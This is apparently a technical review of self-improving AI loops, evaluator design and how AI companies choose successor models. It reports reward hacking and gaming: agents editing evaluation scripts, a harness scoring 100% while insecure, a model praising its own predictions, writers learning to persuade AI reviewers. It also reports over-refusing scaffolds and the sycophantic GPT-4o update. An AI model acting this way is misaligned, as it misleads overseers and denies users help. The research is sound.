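| Hard minimum | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Alternating between the two objectives | 70.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Tchebycheff | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

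Selecting on security alone made the code secure on three more tasks but did not raise joint success. The hard minimum made the code secure on only one more task, as expected, since it stops rewarding security once a harness reaches the minimum. A minimum that rose with every improvement would keep selecting for improvement, as the Tchebycheff rule does, but Yu and colleagues did not test one.

The Tchebycheff rule beats the weighted sum by 6.7 points in joint success, or two tasks out of 30. Even if its harness won both of those tasks and lost none, the betting gate PACE would raise its stake only from 1 to 2.25, and it needs 20 to accept a change. The figures are averages of three runs, which should strengthen the evidence, but it is hard to say by how much because the variation between runs isn't reported. Every average in the table also equals a whole number of tasks out of 30, which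 would be surprising if the runs had varied much.

Most of the 20-point lead in security is of little use, because four of the six extra secure programs didn't work. With the Tchebycheff rule, the code was secure on 28 tasks, but on five of those it didn't work. With the weighted sum, the code was secure on 22 tasks and failed to work on one of them.

The versions that combined both objectives also shared two features unrelated to the acceptance rule. One is factored editing, where the proposer changes tools, skills or control logic separately and labels each change as general or benchmark-specific. The other is an orchestrator that plans a new workflow for each task. Without either feature, the Tchebycheff rule reached a joint success rate of 63.3%. Factored editing raised this to 66.7%, and adding the orchestrator raised it to 76.7%. Together the two features added four successful tasks,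 while switching from a weighted sum to the Tchebycheff rule added two.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the acceptance rule alone does not explain their margin. They didn't run the weighted sum without the two features, so we can't tell from their results which rule would do better in a simpler loop.

The results also don't show that the Tchebycheff rule reaches agents that a weighted sum can't. On BaxBench, a second benchmark where agents write complete web backends, one run ended with two undominated harnesses. The first scored 75.0% on functionality and 60.7% on security, and the second scored 71.4% and 64.3%. A weighted sum can miss an undominated harness only when there are at least three, so suitable weights could have selected either of these.

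Yu and colleagues also tested whether having a second objective helps at all. They ran meta-harness, an older system that summarises past results and rewrites the whole harness at once, with three kinds of feedback. The next table shows average joint success over the evolve tasks and two sets of held-out tasks.

| Feedback to meta-harness | SecRepoBench | BaxBench |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 44.4 | 42.9 |
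| Functionality only | 47.8 | 45.2 |
| Security only | 44.4 | 47.6 |
| Both | 51.1 | 52.4 |

Using both measures gave the best average on each benchmark, but it beat the better single measure by only about three tasks out of 90 on SecRepoBench and four out of 84 on BaxBench. On the SecRepoBench evolve tasks alone, functionality-only feedback scored higher, 56.7% to 53.3%. This is modest evidence for a second objective, though it is cleaner than most because the system stayed the same.

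### Gains on unfamiliar tasks

The most striking result in the Harmony Harness experiments came on tasks unlike those the loop had learned from. On SecRepoBench, these tasks involved types of crash absent from the evolve tasks. Yu and colleagues compared their system with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which they gave a single reward combining functionality and security. The gains below are in percentage points over the unevolved agent.

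| Benchmark and system | Security gain, evolve tasks | Security gain, unfamiliar tasks | Joint gain, evolve tasks | Joint gain, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecRepoBench, Darwin Gödel Machine | 20.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | −3.4 |
| SecRepoBench, Harmony Harness | 36.6 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| BaxBench, Darwin Gödel Machine | 10.7 | 3.6 | 14.2 | −3.6 |
| BaxBench, Harmony Harness | 21.4 | 10.7 | 25.0 | 10.7 |

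On SecRepoBench, Harmony Harness kept 55% of its security gain and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept none. The 55% understates Harmony Harness's result, because its gain in joint success was the same on both sets of tasks and all the security it lost was in code that didn't work anyway. The contrast is weaker on BaxBench, where Harmony Harness kept half of its security gain and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept about a third, though that third is one task out of an original three.

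The Darwin Gödel Machine's losses should not be blamed on its single score. Yu and colleagues found that several of its agents had written the typical faults of the evolve tasks into their own code. One agent's code treated every task as a case of reading past the end of a buffer while decoding UTF-8 text. Such an agent does well on both functionality and security as long as the faults stay the same, so a rule that kept the two scores separate would have accepted it too.

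Harmony Harness has defences against this problem. One editing step looks for assumptions that hold only on the current benchmark and replaces them or moves them out of the general part of the harness. A language model also estimates the risk that each change is overfitted. It is not given the failures that prompted the change, because almost any edit looks reasonable next to a failure it fixes.

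Another experiment suggests that the way the system edits harnesses strongly affects its results. On 60 held-out tasks, the unevolved agent had a joint success rate of 43.3%. Rewriting the whole harness at once lowered this to 35.0%, while factored editing raised it to 58.3% and adding the orchestrator raised it further to 76.7%. Yu and colleagues say that the objective, budget and starting point were the same throughout. Elsewhere they attribute the 35.0% result to a lack of feedback from running the code, so the experiment may have changed both the editing method and the feedback, but neither is a change to the acceptance rule.

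Yu and colleagues tested the weighted sum only on the evolve tasks. Testing that version on the unfamiliar tasks, with factored editing and the orchestrator still in place, would show whether separate objectives help security carry over to them.

Their largest test is good evidence that the evolved harness itself carries over to another benchmark. They took the harness evolved on BaxBench and ran it on CWEval, a set of 357 short programming tasks in five languages. Compared with the same model in a standard harness, joint success rose from 73.1% to 87.4%, a gain of about 51 tasks. The extra security slightly reduced functionality, from 91.9% to 89.9%.

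### Adding safety to a search for capability

Functionality and security often improved together in these experiments. Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, chose two objectives that conflict more. They evolved scaffolds, which coordinate several calls to a language model, for example by having copies of the model debate an answer. They scored each scaffold for accuracy on a capability benchmark and for safety, which they measured by sending it harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals.

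The system groups similar scaffolds and takes parents from the Pareto frontier of each group. A version with only the capability objective takes the most accurate scaffold in each group instead. Each search ran for 20 generations and produced ten scaffolds per generation.

Rosser and Foerster conclude that the search with two objectives found more capable scaffolds than the search for capability alone. The raw scores seem to support this on two of the three benchmarks, but the two searches used different test samples, on which even the starting scaffolds scored very differently. It is fairer to compare each search with the best starting scaffold reported on its own sample.

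| Benchmark | Two objectives: best start → most capable | Capability only: best start → evolved |
|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 78.0 → 79.0 | 70.4 → 72.3 |
| MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 81.6 → 85.2 | 82.6 → 82.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.4 → 39.2 | 39.4 → 41.2 |

On this reading, capability-only search gained slightly more on DROP, and two-objective search gained more on MMLU and GPQA. Most individual scores are uncertain by three to six points in either direction, so the experiment doesn't settle which search finds more capable scaffolds. Rosser and Foerster suggest that a second benchmark might help by making it easier to tell good scaffolds from ones that scored well by chance. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

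The case for a second objective is much stronger when that objective is safety. On MMLU, the two-objective search found a scaffold that scored 84.0% on capability and 84.4% on safety, while the scaffold from the capability-only search scored 82.4% and 58.0%. The first scaffold was 26 points higher on safety with no visible loss of capability, but its helpfulness, at 76.0%, was about ten points below that of the starting scaffolds.

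On DROP, capability traded off against safety. The most capable scaffold scored 79.0 on reading comprehension and 46.4% on safety, while the safest scored 62.0 and 86.0%. Rosser and Foerster reported the safest scaffold as the best overall because they made the final choice by adding the two scores. The frontier had kept both scaffolds, so the most capable one was still available to anyone who mainly needed reading comprehension.

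Some scaffolds raised their safety scores by being less helpful. The highest safety score in the experiment, 95.2%, came from a scaffold evolved on GPQA that tended to refuse questions outside its subject. Rosser and Foerster detected this with TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark they used to check helpfulness. The scaffold scored 49.6% on it, compared with about 87% for the best starting scaffolds. They excluded such scaffolds before choosing the best one, and the best remaining scaffold on GPQA had a safety score of only 49.2%. Scoring capability and safety separately did not prevent this problem, because a scaffold that always refuses can still be on the frontier at the safe end.

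In one version of Harmony Harness, Yu and colleagues let the proposer read the grader's raw error messages and accepted any child whose functional pass rate didn't fall. Measured results on the 30 SecRepoBench tasks reached 100% for functionality, security and both together, but when the researchers inspected the code the winning harness had written, they found it wasn't secure.

The researchers had locked the scoring files and restored them before every evaluation, so the agent hadn't tampered with the grader. They blame using the same tasks both to guide the proposer and to decide what to accept, and say their own acceptance rule needs held-out tests for the same reason.

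### What an archive contributes

An archive of undominated candidates can help even when there is only one metric. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that improves the prompts in an AI system and treats each task as a separate measure. Suppose that, of four tasks, prompt P solves 1, 2 and 3, prompt Q solves only 4, and prompt R solves 1 and 2.

1. GEPA lists the best prompts for each task: P and R for tasks 1 and 2, P for task 3 and Q for task 4.
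2. It drops R, because P dominates it.
3. It chooses the next parent at random, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each prompt is best. P has a three-quarters chance and Q has one quarter.
4. A language model reads records of the parent's attempts, including any error messages, and rewrites the prompt.
5. If the new prompt beats its parent on a small batch of tasks, it joins the pool and GEPA tests it on the full selection set.

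A greedy search would always start from P, because P has the highest average score. GEPA sometimes starts from Q, which may contain an instruction needed for task 4. It can also merge two prompts. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score, so this last step still selects by a single score.

Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, by 6% on average and used up to 35 times fewer rollouts, or complete runs of the system. It also beat the leading prompt optimiser, MIPROv2, by more than 10%. These results are strong for the method as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of the frontier. GRPO changes a model's weights in response to numerical rewards, whereas GEPA learns from written records of what went wrong. Agrawal and colleagues give this difference as the main reason to expect GEPA to do better.

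MOAE, Jiang and colleagues' method for refining a single request, is a more direct test of an archive. It makes one attempt, then two rounds of three more, one per objective, for seven rollouts in total. Trajectory quality means how well the agent uses its tools along the way, and safety here means resisting instructions hidden in tool outputs. Each new request starts from the original instructions, so the method repeats refinement without recursion.

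MOAE was tested on the 180 requests in the validation set of TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips with budgets and other constraints, and then tested again with components removed one at a time. The table shows changes from the first attempt with the language model Gemma-4-31B. All measures except the share of valid runs range from 0 to 1.

| Version | Task score | Trajectory quality | Runs with no invalid or wasted steps | Safety risk |
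|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MOAE | +0.096 | +0.012 | +35.9 points | −0.096 |
| No archive | +0.087 | +0.008 | +26.1 points | −0.079 |
| No targeted rewriting | +0.044 | +0.009 | +21.7 points | −0.055 |
| No diagnosis of failures | +0.047 | +0.011 | +31.7 points | −0.079 |

Without the archive, MOAE still achieved about 90% of its gain in task score and 80% of its reduction in risk. Removing the targeted rewriting eliminated more than half of the gain in task score. The archive helped more with improving all three measures at once. The search found an attempt that did so on 13.9% of requests with the archive (roughly 25 of 180) and on 8.9% without it (roughly 16). Jiang and colleagues caution that several of the confidence intervals for these search measures overlap.

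An archive may contribute less than expected if its members are too similar. Yu and colleagues note that systems such as AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's agent for evolving programs, often maintain variety by measuring how much the candidates' code differs. But for whole harnesses, how much two of them differed in code was almost unrelated to how much they differed in results. The correlation was only 0.03 among 31 BaxBench harnesses with test scores. Giving each incumbent its own weights avoids measuring code, but Yu and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee different behaviour either.

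### Weighted sums, repeated attempts and cost

Jiang and colleagues also compared MOAE with a weighted-sum search, which combined MOAE's three objectives into a single score with equal weights. This search kept only its best attempt so far and replaced it only when a new attempt had a higher total. A third method, best-of-7, ran the original instructions seven times without learning from one attempt to the next. All three methods chose their final result by MOAE's usual rule, which applies minimums first and then priorities. The token counts are averages per request.

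| Language model | Method | Task score | Trajectory quality | Safety risk | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Weighted sum | 0.546 | 0.964 | 0.391 | 459,000 |
| Qwen3-30B | Best-of-7 | 0.557 | 0.969 | 0.369 | 477,000 |
| Qwen3-30B | MOAE | 0.585 | 0.972 | 0.400 | 451,000 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Weighted sum | 0.792 | 0.972 | 0.207 | 399,000 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Best-of-7 | 0.816 | 0.967 | 0.280 | 392,000 |
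| Gemma-4-31B | MOAE | 0.844 | 0.974 | 0.208 | 397,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Weighted sum | 0.643 | 0.926 | 0.280 | 423,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Best-of-7 | 0.705 | 0.919 | 0.244 | 438,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MOAE | 0.726 | 0.935 | 0.179 | 396,000 |

MOAE had a higher task score and better trajectories than the weighted sum with all three models. The weighted sum was very slightly safer with two of them, and MOAE was clearly safer with DeepSeek. But best-of-7 also beat the weighted sum on task score every time, which suggests that this weighted-sum search was a weak baseline.

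The way each method makes its final choice may explain part of this. MOAE and best-of-7 choose from all seven attempts, while the weighted-sum search chooses only from those its score had accepted. It may therefore have discarded an attempt that had a slightly lower total but would have been the best under the final rule. If so, some of MOAE's lead comes from keeping every attempt until the end, which a weighted-sum search could do just as easily.

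The task scores were closer together on 200 further requests from the benchmark's test set, at 0.861 for MOAE, 0.852 for best-of-7 and 0.840 for the weighted sum. MOAE also had the best trajectory quality and the lowest risk on these requests.

Jiang and colleagues also tested MOAE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain attacks meant to hijack the agent. With Qwen3 and the benchmark's official attacks, MOAE completed 57.8% of tasks and no attack succeeded. Best-of-7 completed 51.6%, and 7.8% of the attacks (five of 64) succeeded. They didn't run the weighted sum on AgentDojo, so these results are evidence for guided search over repeated attempts but don't show how MOAE compares with combining objectives into one score.

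Different weights could improve the results of a single-score search. When Jiang and colleagues gave safety half of the total weight, the weighted-sum search with Gemma reached a risk of 0.142 and a task score of 0.742. None of the four ways they report of choosing from MOAE's candidates matches or beats this result on all three measures. The choice that puts safety first has a lower risk, 0.063, but also a lower task score, 0.650. So a single-score search with well-chosen weights can find a compromise that the multi-objective search, at least as they used it, did not offer.

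With a single score, each new set of weights requires another search at about 400,000 tokens per request, whereas all four of MOAE's choices come from the same seven attempts. MOAE's advantage here matters little to a team that already knows its priorities and expects to keep them.

Keeping the objectives separate added almost no tokens to MOAE's search, since nearly all the tokens went to running the agent, and every search method ran it seven times. All of these searches used many more tokens than a single attempt. MOAE used about seven times as many, and took around ten minutes per request on the two models that the researchers ran themselves.

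A self-improvement loop can run its search once and reuse the result, but the agent it produces may cost more to run. Yu and colleagues evolved an agent using two objectives, neither of which was cost. On BaxBench, it used about 63,000 tokens per task, twice as many as the agent it started from.

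## Revising the evaluation as the system improves

Even a sound gate can't use a test to select better candidates if every candidate passes it. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, evolved programs for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for many variables that satisfy a list of conditions. In one search, they scored programs by the share of 320-variable problems they solved. The starting program could already solve most problems with up to 453 variables, so its score had little room to rise. After 62 new designs, the limit was still 453 variables.

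A test gradually becomes less useful as scores approach 100%. Halving an agent's failures adds 20 points to a score of 60% but only one point to a score of 98%, which is a single task on a 100-task test.

A learned judge can end up giving every submission its top score while the work is still poor. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) kept one AI reviewer fixed while a loop evolved agents that write scientific papers. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writing agent's validation papers, far above the acceptance rate for human papers in the same dataset.

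Letting the loop write harder tests is one remedy, but it also lets the loop write easier ones. An agent that solves 60 tasks out of 100 can reach 100% by deleting the other 40, and a gate that checks only the score will accept the change. In preliminary experiments with fewer restrictions, Zhang and colleagues saw agents modify their evaluation scripts and select favourable results.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its judges

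The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets its evaluators evolve but holds them to a standard that the loop can't edit. It uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search method. Each entry in its archive contains task agents (such as a paper writer), evaluators (such as a reviewer) and a meta agent that can edit all of them. People supply the standard, called the anchor, which is a fixed set of examples with known answers. For reviewers, these examples are papers with their real accept or reject decisions.

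1. The system freezes one evaluator for a period called an epoch, and this evaluator grades every writer.
2. The search meanwhile produces new writers and new reviewers, and tests the reviewers on the anchor.
3. At a checkpoint, the reviewer with the best anchor score takes over. The incumbent stays if there is a tie.
4. If the reviewer changes, the system deletes every grade the old one gave. It grades old writers again only when the search returns to them.

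The anchor score is deliberately conservative. It is the 5% quantile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F count the evaluator's right and wrong answers. A new evaluator with five right answers out of five scores about 0.61, so it does not replace an incumbent with 80 out of 100, which scores about 0.73.

Deleting the old grades was essential. When Iacob and colleagues kept them, replacing the evaluator hardly changed the ranking of agents. But regrading everything takes a lot of computation, so the evaluator can be replaced only at checkpoints, which come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, this schedule requires repeating at most 16,383 grades, while allowing a replacement after every evaluation could require repeating about 75 million.

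If the system tests every evaluator on the whole anchor, each replacement must raise accuracy on it, so the loop can't lower its standard on those examples. This also limits how many times the evaluator can be replaced. With 100 equally weighted examples, there can be at most 100 replacements, and an evaluator that gets every example right can't be replaced, even by a better one.

### Better papers or more persuasive ones

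Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a similar search that kept its evaluators fixed. Each writer produced 100 papers, and four AI reviewers judged them. The table shows the percentage that each reviewer accepted.

| Reviewer | Fixed-evaluator writer | Red Queen writer, similar cost | Best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana prompt | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Published Hyperagents reviewer | 12 | 43 | 40 |
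| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64 | 81 | 86 |
| Red Queen reviewer | 10 | 29 | 31 |
| Average | 21.8 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

The best writer used about five times as many search tokens as the fixed-evaluator writer, but most of the gain was already present when their token use was similar. The gain also doesn't depend on a reviewer that favors these writers. Without the Red Queen reviewer, the first writer averages 25.7% and the last averages 43.7%.

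The evolved writers have become better at persuading AI reviewers, including three that played no part in their evolution, but the papers themselves may be no better. The writers worked from titles and abstracts, and no human expert read the papers. The AI reviewers also disagreed, with acceptance rates for the same writer ranging from 5% to 86% depending on the reviewer.

For olympiad proofs, where the anchor was a set of human grades, the evolved grader was more accurate than the best grader from the fixed-evaluator search and took a third of the search cost to find, though the evidence for higher accuracy is weak. In a separate comparison on 548 proofs, the full system's grader agreed with the human grade 67.3% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the grader from the fixed-evaluator search, a difference well within the margin of error. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of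 7, against 4.07 for a hand-built system. Without the grader that had evolved alongside it, the prover averaged 4.03 and the hand-built system 4.08.

### What the anchor misses

A reviewer that accepts everything gets only half of a balanced anchor right, so the anchor detects general leniency. It can't detect leniency towards work unlike its examples, which an evolving agent is likely to produce. For example, the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search was the most accurate on human papers, at 88%, but it accepted 64% to 86% of AI-written papers, compared with 45% of the human ones.

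Iacob and colleagues dealt with this by collecting the AI-written papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them:

Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4,

where p₊ and p₋ are accuracy on the anchor's accepted and rejected papers and r is the share of the collected papers that the reviewer rejects. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of AI-written ones, though its accuracy on human papers fell to 80%. Equal rates sound fair, but they are correct only if the two groups are equally good, which nobody checked. The formula simply assumes that every collected paper deserved rejection.

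The coding results raise a different doubt, about whether the evolving reviewers improved the coder. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the coder that evolved alongside code reviewers solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the fixed-evaluator coder solved 21 (75.0%). The reviewer was replaced three times before the search produced the winning coder, and its anchor score rose each time. Yet these early reviewers accepted nearly every patch, including most that failed the tests. Only the last reviewer could usefully tell good patches from bad, and it arrived after the winning coder had been written. It may have helped the search identify that coder, but it can't have guided the edits that produced it. Shared code is a more likely explanation for the coder's advantage, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected both coder and reviewer.

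Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that an anchor ties the evaluation to what its examples can measure. They suggest using the anchor as a guardrail and adding other objectives. That seems right, but the added objectives also need checking, as the collected papers show.

### Objectives that vote on one another

Zhang and colleagues had no fixed anchor for the objectives in their main 3-SAT search. One language-model agent wrote objectives (formulas for scoring solvers), while others planned and wrote the solvers. The combined archive held 414 solver designs and 42 objectives, including one from a human expert. Early objectives scored solvers by extrapolating from small problems, while later ones rewarded the largest problem a solver had solved.

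To combine them, the system has every objective rank every design. It then measures how far each pair of objectives agrees using Kendall's τ, which is the share of design pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Each objective's weight is proportional to

max(median τ with the other objectives, 0) · 0.9^age,

where age counts the rounds since the objective was created. After seven rounds an objective has lost just over half its weight. A design's final score is the weighted average of its ranks.

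Suppose three objectives have a τ of 0.8 with one another and −0.4 with a fourth. Each of the three has a median τ of 0.8, while the fourth has a median of −0.4 and gets no weight. This is useful if the fourth is faulty, but the fourth would also get no weight if it were right and the other three shared an error.

The vote did correct a mistake. The expert's objective ranked design 247 second, whereas the consensus ranked it 172nd. The design ranked high on the expert's objective because its results on small problems fitted a smooth curve almost perfectly, but nobody had tested it beyond 320 variables.

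But 23 closely correlated objectives held 74% of the total weight. A meta agent that adjusted the weights by judging each objective against the research goal raised that share to 90%. It did shift weight towards performance on large problems, but it used the same language model as the agent that wrote the objectives, so it may have overlooked the same things.

The leading design under the consensus was much faster than a tuned baseline on "planted" problems, which are built around a known solution and were the kind used in the search. On new planted problems with 2,560 variables, it needed a median of about 655,000 steps, while the baseline had solved fewer than half of them after 25 million, a reduction of more than 38-fold. But on hard problems without a planted solution, the design needed 74% more steps than the baseline. Agreement among the objectives could not have revealed this, because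 they all scored results on planted problems.

It is doubtful that evolving the objectives caused the speed-up. In new searches of 166 designs each, the full consensus reached 1,280 variables. The expert's objective, held fixed, reached 2,560 in one run and 640 in another, and the run that reached 2,560 found the fastest solver of all. Zhang and colleagues argue that consensus protects against the blind spots of a single objective. Design 247 supports their argument, but the full consensus had only one new run, which is too few to show that its results vary less than a single objective's.

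### Models that judge their own training data

A self-rewarding model judges the answers it writes and then trains on the result, so it needs no separate judge. Chen and colleagues trace this approach to *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The hope is that writing and judging improve together. The approach fails when the model's own bad answers get into its training data.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple form of training in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. With a penalty of equal weight for moving away from the current model, the model maximises its score by squaring each answer's probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong answer. If the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, that rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two. If it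 starts at 40%, it falls to 31% and then 16%. The training makes the model more likely to give the answer it already gives most often, which raises accuracy on questions it usually gets right and lowers it on the others.

The problem remains even with a separate judge if the model can influence that judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how an environment will respond to an agent. The model learned to raise its reward by praising its own predictions. The developers responded partly by basing some of the reward on fixed rules, which praise can't affect.

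### Letting the agent choose what to improve

In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave an agent control over the goal as well. The agent, a 27-billion-parameter model with a minimal harness, could retrain its weights or rewrite its harness over ten rounds of up to three hours. The researchers told it to improve its capabilities, avoid regressions and devise its own tests. Each accepted version carried out the next round. In other runs, the researchers named a broad area to improve. They hid four benchmarks from the agent and used them only to measure the results, shown here as percentages.

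| Goal | Science questions | Competition maths | Terminal tasks | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| Agent's own choice | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Agentic tasks | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |

The agent improved without seeing a benchmark, but every run ended with a lower score on at least one. The same happened in all eight runs where a stronger outside model improved the agent, so a gate requiring Pareto dominance would have rejected all twelve final agents. Some of the drops are small enough to be chance, but the knowledge run's drop on science questions, about 24 questions out of 198, probably isn't.

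Nothing enforced the instruction to avoid regressions. The controller accepted any version that was valid and could run, even if it made the agent less capable. In a run that aimed to improve the factual benchmark score, the agent could request its scores on that benchmark but still finished at 65.6%, more than 16 points below where it started. A gate with its own tests could have blocked that decline. The agent could still choose the goal, but it wouldn't have the final say on whether it had met it.

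### Whether the signal must come from outside

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) argue that a system training on its own output cannot tell good data from bad. The signal that selects the data must therefore come from outside the model, depend on the real consequences of its actions and be hard to manipulate. They don't think a second model can provide this signal, because the two models tend to start cooperating tacitly. *CARE*, the customer-service system, is less strict and uses a separate model to diagnose failures, because a model that diagnosed its own failures would reinforce its errors. A person approves each new version.

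A model can get an outside signal without outside data. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that a model can write its own conjectures and proofs, and a proof checker will still reject the invalid proofs. Getting such a signal is harder in fields where the evaluator itself has to improve.

Dodgson and colleagues tested their idea with agents that wrote code to free up storage in a simulated computer network. The agents trained only on attempts that gained space. Three lines of agents started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and went through 13 versions, with these results in separate tests:

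| Training data | Space freed, version 1 | Version 10 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier rounds | 3.1% | 17.1% | 16.6% |
| Three latest rounds | 3.4% | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| Three best earlier rounds | 4.3% | 11.6% | 5.7% |

The first line of agents improved fivefold, and most of its gain carried over to a Windows-based system. The third line lost most of its progress even though its signal came from the same source, so an outside signal isn't sufficient. The experiment can't show that an outside signal is necessary, because no line used its own judgement to select its data.

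Other results count against the strong form of the claim. ELITE, the coding system without task scores, improved using a language model's judgement and basic checks that the code worked, and the agent in *RSI-Env* improved using tests it devised itself. Both also accepted changes that made them worse, without detecting the decline. A loop can evidently improve for a while using its model's existing knowledge, but it needs independent evidence to distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones.

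Free storage is a proxy for anything else people might want from an agent, although Dodgson and colleagues say that selecting on real consequences makes it impossible to optimise a proxy. The agents sometimes damaged the simulated network so badly that the researchers had to replace it, and an attempt that freed space still counted as a success.

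## How AI companies choose successor models

When an AI company considers replacing one whole model with another, people still make the decision. They consider benchmark results, user reactions, experienced testers' impressions, safety evaluations and costs. OpenAI's detailed published accounts of this process describe no formula for turning the results into a decision.

### What AI does and what people decide

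AI now does much of the work that leads up to choosing a successor model. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 report from the company's own institute. Another copy of Claude checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. That is useful, but Claude now both proposes changes and helps evaluate them, so the reviewer could miss flaws that come from a weakness both copies share.

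Claude also runs experiments. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

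Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week, and the agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, so Anthropic could not simply apply the method to Claude's successors despite its nearly perfect score.

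It is less clear how well Claude chooses what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked several models what they would have done. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for a model from five months earlier. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the same judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

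For now, people at Anthropic choose the problems, set the criteria and decide which results to trust. They can do only a limited amount of this work, and human code review is already a bottleneck.

### What the companies measure

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to ChatGPT at the time. Its developers tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into one candidate, which went through four kinds of check:

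- **Offline evaluations** measured mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness on fixed sets of tasks.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks".
- **Safety evaluations** tested for dangerous abilities and responses, and some of them could block a launch.
- **A/B tests** gave the candidate to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing model.

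The number of safety tests has since grown. A system card is a document a company publishes about a model's safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes separate tests for harmful requests, attempts to bypass safeguards, health advice and false statements. Other tests check whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users about its code or tries to evade monitoring. OpenAI also simulated the model's use inside the company to predict how often it would misbehave, and two outside organisations ran their own evaluations.

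AI companies use different measures when they present a new model to the public. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, emphasises professional work, computer use, efficiency and cost. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI measured Astra at 5.2 percentage points above its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. Astra therefore dominates its predecessor on those two measures. OpenAI also put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but those scores are less comparable because Astra's covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113.

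Some of these benchmarks have priorities built into their scoring. One test of legal work gives zero to any submission with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, however good the rest is.

Companies can also select more than one model. On one coding benchmark, Sol scored within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task. OpenAI sells both, so customers can decide whether Astra's higher score is worth the extra cost.

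### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the rollout the next day and recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

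In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not considering how people's conversations with ChatGPT change over time. Its longer report a few days later traced the problem to several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal during reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

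Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but they could still fail together. Suppose, hypothetically, that the existing reward scores a candid answer 10 points above a flattering one, and two changes each give the flattering answer 6 extra points. The candid answer still wins by 4 points with either change alone, but the flattering answer wins by 2 with both. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither report includes an experiment that removes one change at a time, so it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

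The review gave conflicting results. Offline evaluations generally looked good, although none of those used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

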